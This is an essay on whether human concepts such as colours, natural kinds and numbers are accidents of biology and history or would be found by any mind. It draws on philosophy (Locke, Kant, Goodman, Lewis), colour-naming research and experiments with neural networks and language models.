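# Whether human concepts are accidents of history and biology or reflect something any mind would find

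## What it would mean for a concept to be more than a human accident

A concept is a way of grouping or describing things, which a mind uses to predict, reason and act. Red, seven, species, force, cup and wrong are all concepts. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether people discover concepts in the world or make them. If people make them, they would have made different ones had their bodies, history or surroundings been different. The question now matters in practice because AI systems form their own groupings as they learn, and anyone who wants to understand or direct those systems needs to know how closely the groupings will resemble human ones.

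Seven stars in the Great Bear form the figure that English speakers call the Plough or the Big Dipper. Five of them travel through space together, but the other two, Dubhe and Alkaid, lie well behind and happen to be in nearly the same direction from Earth. An astronomer on a planet elsewhere in the galaxy would have no reason to group these seven stars. A chemist on that planet, however, would find the same gap between chlorine and argon that we do. Every chlorine atom has seventeen protons in its nucleus and every atom of argon, the next element, has eighteen. No atom can fall between them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out. Chlorine is the usual example of a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world whether or not anyone draws it, so that learning about some members tells you about the rest.

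Which human concepts are like the Plough, and which are like chlorine? Most of the interesting ones are not obviously either.

### Concepts and claims

A concept can be apt or inapt, meaning good or bad for the predicting and reasoning that someone wants to do with it, but it can't be true or false. "Whales are mammals" is true and "whales are fish" is false, and both claims use the same concept of a whale. So the question people sometimes ask, whether a concept expresses a transcendent truth that holds for any mind anywhere, rests on a mistake if taken literally.

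The philosopher Theodore Sider holds that the best description of the world must consist of truths and must also capture the world's structure. Moore stresses in *Carving at the Joints*, a review of Sider's 2011 book, that these are separate requirements, since one can accumulate truths without getting any closer to the structure. For example, "Dubhe belongs to the Plough" is true however little the Plough matters to astrophysics.

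Talk of transcendent truth must therefore mean something else. It could mean that the concept marks a division that exists whether or not anyone has the concept, or that any capable mind would need the concept. These often go together, but not always. Any creature that moves around needs something like the concept "nearby", but things are nearby only relative to a position. Conversely, chlorine atoms come in two stable forms, one with two more neutrons than the other. That division is as real as any in chemistry, but a civilisation could go a very long time without needing a concept for it.

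### Three ways to depend on us

A concept can fall short of universality by depending on a particular culture's history, on human senses and needs, or on the learner being in a situation and under pressures much like ours. A fully universal concept would depend on none of these.

| The concept depends on | A mind arrives at it only if it has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History | a particular culture's past | Tuesday |
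| Body | human senses or needs | sweet |
| Circumstances | a position and pressures like ours | the Sun, as opposed to the stars |
| None of these | the ability to learn about the world | chlorine, if anything |

Locke (1689) used the Sun example in *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he remarked that one observer's sun might be another's star. A creature with no eyes like ours and no shared past with us could still contrast its sun with the stars, as long as it lived close to one star and far from the others.

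This scale applies to concepts, not words. Humphry Davy named chlorine in 1810 after the Greek for pale green, so the name depends partly on Greek and on human colour vision, but the grouping by protons depends on neither. A concept can also depend on several things at once. Dependence doesn't make a concept defective, and "sweet" is an excellent concept for an animal that needs sugar. We can use the scale to predict who else would have a concept, and under what conditions.

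### Carvers, clocks and categories

Philosophers still use an image from Plato for the view that divisions come first and good concepts follow them. In the dialogue *Phaedrus* (in English at the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates praises the skills of bringing scattered particulars together under a single idea and of dividing things by class "where the natural joints are", without breaking the parts as a bad carver would. A little earlier, he observes that everyone understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver", but that people disagree with one another, and even with themselves, about "justice" or "goodness". Socrates is interested in what this means for rhetoric, since people are easier to deceive about the doubtful words, but his observation is also an early recognition that concepts differ in how far minds agree on them.

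The popular carving image is open to doubt. The essay *Plato's joints* compares how a butcher and a biologist treat actual animal joints, and concludes that a body has no single natural division into skeletal parts. The philosopher John Dupré takes a similar view of the world at large. He holds that there are countless cross-cutting ways to classify things, each based on real similarities, and that our interests determine which one we use. Dupré counts this as realism, which is reasonable, because a skeleton with several defensible divisions still has indefinitely many bad ones, such as any that cuts through the middle of the thigh bone.

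Locke gave people a larger role in determining how things are sorted. The nominal essence of gold is the idea that people attach to the word, that of a yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible body. The real essence is the arrangement of gold's tiny parts that produces those qualities. Locke argued that people have to sort by nominal essence because nobody knows the real essences. He compared us to a countryman looking at the great clock at Strasbourg, who sees the hand move but knows nothing of the wheels. He also thought that nature has no gaps to mark where one sort ends and another begins, and cited flying fish and seals as creatures that bridge the supposed divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* reconstructs a further argument, that things resemble one another in so many ways that somebody has to choose which resemblances count. Locke imagined an Englishman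 raised in Jamaica who had never heard of ice and woke one winter morning in England to find the washbasin frozen. He might well call the ice hardened water and not see it as a new kind of thing.

Some of these arguments have held up better than others. The argument from ignorance fails at least for gold, because chemists know that each gold atom has 79 protons and sort by that number. The argument from missing gaps fails at least for elements, because no atom has a number of protons between seventeen and eighteen. But the argument from choice still holds, even in chemistry. Chemists could have sorted atoms by total mass, but they sort by protons because the number of protons determines how an atom combines with others. An engineer who enriches uranium sorts differently, because neutrons matter more for that work. Both divisions exist in the atoms, and people choose between them according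 to their interests. This is consistent with Locke's view, since he never denied that nature makes many things alike.

Immanuel Kant instead located what is universal in the mind. In *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argued that space is the form in which human senses receive anything outside us, and that we can speak of it "solely from the human standpoint". He held that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. He regarded colours and tastes as changes in the perceiver, which may differ even from one person to the next.

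Kant argued that thought, as distinct from the senses, has twelve categories, basic concepts such as cause and substance. He derived them from the forms that any judgement can take. Gomes and Stephenson, in *The Analytic of Concepts*, set out two readings of whether "any judgement" means only human judgement. On the first, the categories are like space in that, for all we know, other minds that think through concepts have different ones. On the second, every mind that receives objects through some kind of senses and thinks about them through concepts must use these twelve. Kant's method supports the second, stronger reading. His derivation seems to start from what such thinking is in general, namely ordering many representations under a common one, and he claims that the resulting list is complete. It is hard for a reader who thinks the categories are merely human to identify what specifically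 human feature narrowed the list.

The stronger reading also faces a difficulty, because it is unclear what kind of truth it would be. If it is a substantive truth that we know without experience, Kant would usually explain that knowledge by how our minds are built, which is a poor basis for a claim about every mind. If it is true by definition, its defenders have to show how exactly these twelve concepts follow from the mere idea of thinking through concepts. Gomes and Stephenson think a defender can resist both objections, and suspect that most readers hold the stronger view by default. On either reading, Kant raises a possibility that the carving image obscures. Every mind that thinks as we do might need the concept of cause, but that alone would not show that causes belong to the world apart from how such minds experience it.

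### Grue

A puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1954 shows why evidence alone cannot determine which concepts a learner should use. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. No object has to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue because it is green, and one that stays underground until 2030 is grue only if it is blue all along.

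Now suppose that people have examined a thousand emeralds, the number used in the teaching notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, and found every one of them green. Every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" fits the record perfectly, and so does "all emeralds are grue". But when a miner digs up emerald number 1,001 on 2 January 2030, the green hypothesis predicts a green stone and the grue hypothesis predicts a blue one. In terms of probability, each hypothesis gives the thousand observations a probability of 1, so that

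$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{all grue}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

The ratio is the same after a thousand emeralds as it was before the first, and a million would not change it. Yet everyone is sure that the next emerald will be green, so something other than the evidence must favour "green".

The most obvious difference between "grue" and "green" is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone observes before 2030 and to green things that nobody observes before then. For a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word that needs a date, because it would have to be defined as "grue if observed before 2030, bleen otherwise".

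Simplicity has the same problem. In a passage that Sider uses in teaching notes, David Lewis showed that anyone can make any theory simple by choosing the vocabulary. However complicated the theory is, we can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds, and then state the theory as "everything is F". Simplicity can therefore rule out grue only if something else has already determined which vocabulary to use.

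Goodman explained the preference for "green" over "grue" by entrenchment, meaning that "green" has a long record in past predictions and "grue" has none. That makes the preference a matter of history. W. V. Quine explained it by an inborn sense of similarity shaped by natural selection, which makes it a matter of biology. Lewis held that the basis for the preference lies in the world itself.

### Natural properties and structure

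Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, began with a broad notion of property, on which any class of things counts as one. The class of all donkeys is a property, and so is the class of three donkeys, a teaspoon and the planet Neptune. Properties in this sense cannot explain why two things are alike, because any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others. These properties carve reality at the joints, Lewis wrote, "and everywhere else as well". He therefore proposed that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause.

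Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, which it is mainly the job of physics to identify (electric charge is a plausible candidate). Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that, on this view, if being green is more natural than being grue, it would have been so even if intelligent life had never existed. Sider extends the idea from properties to every part of a description, including the logical parts, so that one can ask whether "and" comes closer to the world's structure than "or". Critics reply that when some properties seem privileged to us, we are projecting human purposes onto the world.

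Sider thinks the best argument for naturalness is that philosophers keep needing the distinction between natural and unnatural properties in their accounts of laws, causes, meaning and much else, rather than that examples like grue feel wrong. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of Lewis's theories that do without perfectly natural properties. To the extent that these versions succeed, Sider's argument loses its force.

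A more specific problem with using naturalness to defend "green" is that greenness is complicated, as Pruss (2021) points out in *Naturalness and induction*. Roughly, a green thing reflects or emits light with a pronounced peak around 540 nanometres. But a red LED looks white when it is off, so the full definition has to combine reflected and emitted light under "normal conditions", which also need defining. In 1995, Sider raised the related worry that if both "green" and "grue" need infinitely long definitions in the language of fundamental physics, then judging naturalness by length of definition ranks them equal. Lewis thought it unlikely that colours are among the genuine universals.

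Grue shows only that every learner must favour some groupings before seeing any evidence, and that a learner should not favour grue if it is to get by in our world. Creatures with quite different eyes could all reject grue and still disagree about where green ends, or have no use for green at all.

### Could a wholly alien language do as well?

All of this assumes that the world consists of things with properties, and leaves open only which properties are the good ones. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund asks whether that assumption is itself parochial. Eklund imagines an explorer returning from a distant planet whose inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but whose language contains nothing that works like a name or a predicate. The inhabitants have learned when it is appropriate to utter our sentences, but they find it incredible that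 those sentences could be true, because they cannot believe that reality contains objects, properties and relations.

If the explorer is right, there are at least three possible explanations. Only one of the two languages may be able to express truths, the languages may be different notations for the same facts, or reality may contain both kinds of structure, our objects and properties as well as whatever the aliens' words pick out. The last possibility is the most interesting for the question about joints, because it would let two sciences be equally true and equally apt while sharing no concepts. It would also be an extreme version of contingentism, the view, denied by inevitabilists, that an equally successful science could have had fundamentally different results.

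A language can be strange without representing the world differently from ours. Jorge Luis Borges imagined one with no noun for the moon, whose speakers say something like "it mooned", but IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* notes that this language still uses verbs. Eklund considers a language in which every simple sentence consists of two predicates, "FG", and is true when there are as many Fs as Gs. An English speaker can restate every sentence of it, and it seems to be ordinary predication with the verb left out. In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book on the subject, Mahant (2025) explains that the difference has to lie in how the sentences represent the world, not in their grammar.

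Eklund's main reason for thinking such languages possible is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already hit on every kind there could be. That is persuasive as far as it goes. It makes an alien language likely somewhere in the space of possible languages, but not likely that one could support a working science of rocks and rivers, which Eklund treats as a separate question. Mahant raises a difficulty about evidence too. If grammar is such a poor guide to content, then beings who spoke what sounded like perfect English might still mean something alien by it, and we would need some other way to find out. (Quine and Donald Davidson had earlier asked how far translation could settle such matters.)

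### When agreement counts as evidence

Short of meeting Eklund's aliens, the natural way to test whether a concept is a human accident is to see who else has it. But agreement is evidence only to the extent that the parties are independent. Suppose two witnesses say a getaway car was red, and each is four times as likely to say so if it was red as if it was not. If they saw the car separately, their reports together multiply the odds that it was red by sixteen. If both read it in the same newspaper, and the newspaper is no more reliable than either of them, their reports multiply the odds by only four. The second witness adds nothing, because both would repeat the newspaper whether it was right or wrong.

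Two peoples with no contact have separate histories, so a concept they share is probably not an accident of either one's past. But they have the same kind of body and live on the same planet, so the concept could still depend on human biology or circumstances. Testing for dependence on biology requires a learner with different senses, and testing for dependence on circumstances requires a learner in a different situation.

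AI systems could help test whether other minds would find human concepts, but many of them learned from human writing. If a language model turns out to have a concept of justice, or of the Plough, the simplest explanation is that people write about justice and the Plough, and a system that predicts their writing has to keep track of what they write about. At a workshop in Hong Kong in January 2026, summarized in the Berggruen Institute's *After ‘Consciousness’*, the philosopher Lu Qiaoying described AI systems as derivatives of human language and norms, better understood as a mirror than as another subject. Lu was talking about consciousness, but the point applies directly to concepts too.

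AI systems trained on human data can still provide evidence about whether other minds would find our concepts. Their independence from us comes in degrees. A model that learns from photographs has not copied human descriptions, though people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Copying also explains agreement with us much better than it explains disagreement. If a system trained on everything we wrote still sorts things in a way that nobody ever wrote down, it cannot have copied that way of sorting from our writing.

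### Convergence, its cause, and truth

If independent minds agree on a concept, the conclusion that they have found something true about the world depends on three separate claims: that minds converge on the concept, that they converge because of how the world is divided, and that they converge on what is true.

Traditions can agree on a concept for reasons other than the usual explanation, that it matches a real grouping in nature. Chinese astronomers grouped the same seven stars as the Plough and called them the Northern Dipper. Even if neither tradition borrowed from the other, their agreement does not show that the seven belong together, because Dubhe and Alkaid are not physically related to the other five. The seven stars catch the human eye because they are bright and look close together from Earth, where everyone who named them saw them.

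The world can lead people to share a belief that is false. For most of history, nearly everyone who watched the sky concluded that the Sun goes round the Earth, because any observer on a rotating planet sees the Sun move across the sky, whatever the observer's body or past. Their claim was false, even though the concept of the Sun they used to make it was apt. Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics rely on a similar gap between agreement and truth. According to these arguments, people share moral beliefs, but the cause of their agreement had nothing to do with whether those beliefs are true.

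The world may also lead capable minds to converge on the truth but not on our concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect AI systems to think in unfamiliar terms: reality may allow many ways of dividing it, unfamiliar concepts may be more useful than ours, and the truth itself may be very strange. If the truth is strange, learners should agree more with one another and less with us as they improve. According to the essay, this is much more likely for theoretical concepts than for everyday ones, and human history gives that some support. Physicists have replaced most of what the ancient Greeks thought about matter, while the everyday concept of a dog has hardly changed.

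## Colour words

Colour is the clearest case of a concept that the human body shapes. The light from a ripe tomato is a mixture of wavelengths, and fully describing it takes a measure of its power at every wavelength from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Human eyes reduce this light to three numbers, and what people mean by "red" and "green" depends on which three numbers the eyes produce.

### Three numbers from a spectrum

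The retina has three types of cone, the cells that we rely on for colour vision. They are most sensitive near 560, 530 and 420 nanometres, and physiologists call them L, M and S, for long, medium and short. Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, and the L and M bands overlap heavily. Once a cone has absorbed a photon, its response is the same whatever the wavelength was, so wavelength affects only the chance of absorption. If $I(\lambda)$ is the power of the light at wavelength $\lambda$ and $s_L(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of the L cones there, their total response is

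$$r_L=\int I(\lambda)\,s_L(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

and the same formula with $s_M$ or $s_S$ gives the other two responses.

Very different spectra can produce the same three cone responses. Measuring a light every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers. The cones give only three, so the spectrum can be altered in 28 independent ways without changing any cone response. Lights that differ physically but look the same are called metamers. A lamp that emits only at 580 nanometres looks yellow, and so does a suitable mixture of red and green light with nothing near 580 in it. Colour screens have no yellow elements and rely on this effect to make yellow from red and green.

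Which lights look the same depends on the eye. Roughly one man in fifty of European descent is a dichromat who lacks either the L or the M cones and confuses some reds and greens that most people can tell apart. Dogs and most other mammals also have two types of cone. Most birds have four, including one that responds to ultraviolet or violet, so many pairs of lights that match for us would look different to a starling. Honeybees have three types, as we do, but theirs respond to ultraviolet, blue and green, and they see little at the red end of the spectrum. A very intelligent bee with a spectrometer could work out which surfaces humans call red, but it would have no reason of its own to group them together.

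Cones alone don't determine where one colour word should stop and the next begin, because the colours we see shade into one another. Perhaps each language divides the colours arbitrarily.

### 110 languages and 330 chips

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour words from a universal stock of eleven categories: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also proposed that languages add these in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue.

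Berlin and Kay's evidence was thin. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, note that the sample had only 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrialised societies, and that most were represented by a single speaker. All the speakers lived around San Francisco Bay and also spoke English, so their answers may not have been independent.

Researchers set up the World Color Survey to improve on earlier work. Fieldworkers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrial societies to name 330 coloured chips, one at a time. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten steps from black to white. An average of 24 people took part for each language, and the fieldworkers looked for people who spoke only that language.

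Kay and Regier used these data to test whether colour words in different languages cluster together more than chance would predict. They located the centre of each word's range in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two nearby colours roughly tracks how different they look to people. They then added up the distances from each word to the nearest word in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 randomised versions of the data by rotating each language's centres around the hue circle by its own random angle. This preserves the spacing of words within a language but destroys any agreement between languages. The words were more tightly clustered in the real data than in any of the randomised versions.

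The survey's words also matched those in Berlin and Kay's sample more closely than any of 1,000 randomised versions did, so shared industrial culture can't be the whole explanation. English "blue", "green", "purple" and "brown" fall at or very near the places where the survey's words are most concentrated. Another concentration lies between English green and blue, probably because most of the survey's languages cover both with one word. The universal pattern is a statistical tendency, and individual languages depart from it a good deal.

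### Berinmo and Himba

Debi Roberson and her collaborators have emphasised these departures most. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour words. One of them, *nol*, covers green, blue and purple, and another, *wor*, covers yellow, orange, brown and some greens. In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch had reported that even the Dani, whose language has only two basic colour words, found the best examples of English colours easier to remember than other colours. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, found no such advantage among Berinmo speakers after correcting for guessing. They also tested for categorical perception, which occurs when people distinguish two colours more easily if a category boundary lies between them. Both English and Berinmo speakers showed it, but only at boundaries marked in their own language.

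The Berinmo are a tiny community in deep forest, so Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues, in *Color categories*, repeated the work with the Himba, semi-nomadic cattle herders in the deserts of northern Namibia. Himba also has five basic colour words. *Burou* covers most of blue, green and purple, while *dumbu* covers yellows and beiges. The researchers showed people three chips and asked which two looked most alike, in the way that brothers do. Near the boundary between *dumbu* and *burou*, Himba speakers chose the pair that their vocabulary predicted 76% of the time. English speakers chose it 47% of the time, no better than chance, but they did better than the Himba at the boundary between blue and green. Even Himba and Berinmo speakers differed in the expected direction, although their boundaries in that region are only slightly apart.

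Memory followed language too. Twenty-two Himba speakers looked at a pale chip for five seconds, waited thirty seconds, and then tried to find it among forty. After adjusting for how similar the chips look, the researchers found a correlation of 0.56 between which chips Himba speakers confused and which they called by the same name. The correlation between Himba and English speakers' mistakes was only 0.04. These results are weaker evidence against universals than they might seem, because someone who has to remember a colour for half a minute may well remember its name instead. The similarity task doesn't have this problem, but only twelve Himba speakers took part in it.

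I don't think these findings really conflict with the clustering. Kay and Regier tested where the centres of colour categories fall across many languages, while the Himba and Berinmo experiments tested how a person's own category boundaries affect judgement and memory. It could easily be true that centres tend to fall in certain places and that people learn the boundaries.

The number of colour words a community needs also depends on how its members live. The Himba have a rich secondary vocabulary for the hides of cattle and goats. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colours unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest. The familiar categories appeared only in rudimentary form, when the researchers analysed how the words were distributed across the whole community.

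### Why a three-word system falls where it does

In *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007), Regier, Kay and Khetarpal proposed an explanation for both the agreement and the variation. On their account, a good set of colour words groups colours that look alike under the same word and puts colours that look different under different words. Human colour space is irregular in shape. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. This irregularity makes some ways of dividing the space better than others, but more than one way is good.

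Regier, Kay and Khetarpal tested this by rotating each language's naming system around the hue circle, keeping the shapes of the categories the same. Most languages' systems scored best in their original position. But they considered systems of at most six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied the same criterion to larger systems and got mixed results for seven to ten categories and poor results for eleven.

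Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, gave the idea a more general form, using a principle from information theory called the information bottleneck. A speaker sees a colour and has a meaning $m$ in mind. Because perception is imprecise, $m$ is a spread of probability over the possible colours $u$. The speaker then says a word $w$ with probability $q(w\mid m)$. The complexity of the vocabulary is the amount of information the word carries about the meaning,

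$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m)\,q(w\mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(m)$ is how often speakers need to convey each meaning and $q(w)$ is how often they use each word. A language with one word for every colour has a complexity of zero, but its word tells the listener nothing. Accuracy, $I(W;U)$, is the amount of information the word gives the listener about the colour. An efficient language minimises

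$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;U),$$

where $\beta$ says how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

A small example shows how this can fix where the boundaries fall. Imagine six hues in a circle (red, orange, green, turquoise, blue and purple) that people need to mention equally often. A language has three words, each covering two hues. Its complexity is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, whichever hues it pairs.

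Suppose first that the hues are evenly spaced, so a speaker who sees green gives a probability of one half to green and a quarter each to orange and turquoise. Then suppose they come in look-alike pairs: red with orange, green with turquoise, and blue with purple. The speaker now gives three quarters to the right hue and one quarter to its look-alike. The accuracy of each vocabulary, in bits, is as follows.

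| What the three words cover | Evenly spaced hues | Look-alike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange; green and turquoise; blue and purple | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| orange and green; turquoise and blue; purple and red | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| red and turquoise; orange and blue; green and purple | 0.08 | 0.77 |

When hues are evenly spaced, grouping neighbours improves accuracy, but rotating the whole system of categories by one step makes no difference. The same rotation halves accuracy when the hues come in look-alike pairs. The pressure to communicate efficiently therefore explains why compact categories exist, and the unevenness of the colour space explains where they fall.

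The example also shows why a language might stop at three words. If the hues are evenly spaced, giving each its own word adds a full bit of complexity but only 0.31 bits of accuracy, which is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above about 3.2. The real space of 330 chips is much finer, and the first few words add nearly a bit of accuracy for every bit of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that an average $\beta$ of 1.03 fitted the survey's languages, and that small differences in $\beta$ accounted for much of the variation between them.

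All the languages came close to the theoretical limit. To check that the limit wasn't too easy to reach, the researchers compared each language with 39 rotated versions of itself, and 93% of the languages did better than all of their rotated versions. The model also predicts soft boundaries and regions where speakers disagree about a colour's name, both of which occur in the survey.

The model's worst mistake is predicting that yellow emerges first. The survey's simplest languages have words for black, white and red but no dominant word for yellow. When Zaslavsky and colleagues replaced CIELAB with CIELUV, another standard colour space, the overall fit stayed about the same but red emerged much earlier. So the predicted order of the categories depends partly on how one models human vision.

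The estimate of how often people need each colour is also somewhat circular, because the researchers derived it from the naming data. They guarded against this by testing the model on languages left out of the estimate. When they assumed equal need for every colour, the languages were still fairly efficient, but the predicted categories resembled the real ones less closely. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) states the natural conclusion in its title.

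*The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* links colour words more directly to the body. It relates a broad two-way division of colours in the survey to cone contrasts, which are how much more or less a colour stimulates each type of cone than its background does. Birds that needed to talk about colour would presumably face the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but their best categories would differ from ours because they have four types of cone.

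### Is the tomato red?

Even if colour categories depend this much on our eyes, colours can still be properties of objects, according to Alex Byrne and David Hilbert. In *Color Realism and Color Science* (2003), they argue that a surface's colour is a matter of its reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Reflectance stays the same from noon to evening while the light reaching the eye changes a lot, which fits the fact that a tomato keeps looking red.

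Metamers look like a problem for this view, because two paints with quite different reflectances can look the same shade of green in daylight. Byrne and Hilbert reply that a colour is a type of reflectance, a large set whose members look alike to people in normal conditions. Whether a paint's reflectance belongs to the set is a physical fact about the paint, and would remain one if everybody died, but only creatures with eyes like ours would be interested in that set.

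C. L. Hardin argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that physics leaves out how colours are related to one another. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but a pure red doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and no surface looks reddish green. Hardin found nothing in reflectances to match this. The explanation seems to be that the nervous system sets red against green and yellow against blue when it combines the signals from the cones. Byrne and Hilbert's best reply is that vision represents surfaces as having proportions of red, yellow, green and blue, and that these proportions correspond to real but complicated features of the reflectance. The redness in orange would then be a property of the surface.

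Hardin's most difficult point for realists is that people with normal colour vision disagree about colour. Asked to pick the light that is pure green, with no blue or yellow in it, they choose wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If a chip has one true shade, most of them must be wrong about it, and nobody knows how to find out which. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and say that there can be unknowable facts about colour. Their position is consistent, but it seems strange that we could be unable to know the colour of a chip in plain view.

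Still, the two sides would predict almost the same thing about who else has the concept of red. Byrne and Hilbert's sets of reflectances exist whether or not anyone picks them out, but so do countless others, including those a bee would pick out. An alien with different eyes could learn which surfaces belong to our set without ever finding it useful.

### Machines that name colours

Artificial systems don't have cones, so they might seem to offer an independent test. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play a guessing game in which one network received a colour chip and sent a single symbol, and the other had to pick out that chip from two. The networks developed vocabularies about as complex and as accurate as human ones, without being shown any human colour words.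 When the researchers allowed continuous signals instead of separate symbols, the systems became more complex and less efficient.

However, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) points out that many efficient colour naming systems don't resemble those of any human language, including some that Chaabouni and colleagues' networks invented. It reports more human-like systems when agents both communicate and pass their language on to new learners.

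Language models have read an enormous amount about colour, so where they agree with people they may just be copying. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the World Color Survey's 330 colour chips, as numbers or as images, and asked them to choose an English colour word for each. Many did badly despite having seen so much English. Larger models trained to follow instructions usually did better, and Google's Gemini 2.0 came close to English speakers. Versions of Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5 divided the colours in ways that looked more like some of the survey's small languages than like English. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because very little text exists in those languages.

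Imel and Zaslavsky then tried to separate what the models had read from how they tend to learn by adapting an experiment with human volunteers. In that experiment, *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, each person learned made-up colour words from a few examples and then named all 330 chips. Some of those answers became the next person's examples. After thirteen rounds, naming systems that had begun at random looked more like the survey's languages, and rotating them made the match worse.

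In the version for language models, the prompt never mentioned colour. It described each chip with three numbers labelled "features" and used nonsense words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". All four models that took part turned random naming systems into efficient ones, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini's systems covered the same range of complexity as human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen settled on simple systems with few distinctions.

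This is good evidence that the models weren't simply reciting English colour words, but much weaker evidence that a mind without human eyes would find human colours. The three numbers were the red, green and blue values used for computer screens, and engineers chose three because people have three types of cone. The models therefore received no information about differences in light that human eyes can't distinguish. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks received CIELAB coordinates, which are even closer to human perception because they derive from experiments in which people adjusted lights until they matched. Imel and Zaslavsky also used CIELAB to score efficiency.

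The models may have recognised the numbers too, since red, green and blue values appear all over the internet next to the names of colours. When Imel and Zaslavsky used CIELAB coordinates instead, every model struggled to match English. They also tested Gemini on circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini had difficulty when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but sorted images of them into neat categories. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that no text online would have taught the model what those numbers look like. If so, Gemini's success with colour probably depended partly on what people have written about colour codes. The rotation test clearly favoured the actual position of the categories only for Gemini, so the other three models may have done little more than group nearby numbers together.

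More recent work with artificial agents mostly concerns how colour words change in use. The agents in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) start from a human colour-naming system, and *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) studies how neural agents name colours in context. Starting from a human vocabulary is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show whether the agents would have developed such a vocabulary themselves.

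A better test of the body's role is to change the eyes and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this in simulations where simple agents invent colour words by playing naming games. Only populations with the human ability to tell neighbouring hues apart reproduced the clustering in the World Color Survey. In other simulations, agents with normal human vision developed good systems whose boundaries could fall anywhere on the hue circle, like the evenly spaced hues in the example above. Agents with dichromatic vision put their boundaries in a few places, which depended on the colours they confused.

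## Numbers and arithmetic

Whole numbers are the human concepts most likely to occur to every capable mind, if any would. Different eyes would give a creature different colour categories, but it is hard to think of any change to the body that would make two and two equal five. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, tried to explain why other minds would also arrive at numbers in an essay about whether people could talk with aliens.

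### Counting machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Minsky starts from the fact that every mind has limited space, time and materials. Evolution and learning both search through possible ways of doing things, and the search would be hopelessly slow if it didn't begin with simple ones. So if only a few simple processes do anything useful, minds that develop separately will come across the same ones.

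To find out what simple processes do, Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest Turing machines one by one. A Turing machine is a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. In one common way of counting them, there are 64 such machines with two symbols and one internal state, 20,736 with two states, and nearly 17 million with three. Minsky and Bobrow got through the first few thousand. Some of the machines simply stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. This is the most primitive form of counting, like adding marks to a tally.

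Minsky's sparseness principle says that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. A short set of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are few such sets. If you slightly change the consequences of arithmetic, usually no short set of rules will produce the changed version. A mind looking for a way to keep track of quantities should therefore find counting long before it finds a slightly different system.

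As a schoolboy, Minsky found it strange that minus times minus is plus, and he spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs. Every multiplication table he tried either made 1 equal to 2 or ended up with no signs at all. (A three-signed system does exist if the signs point 120 degrees apart and one of each adds up to zero. But most of its numbers need two signs at once, and it is part of the complex numbers.) Minsky also invites the reader to leave out the number 4. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, as do 7 and 9, and 5 + 5 has to be 9. The result is ordinary arithmetic, except that 4 is now called "5", 5 is called "6", and so on.

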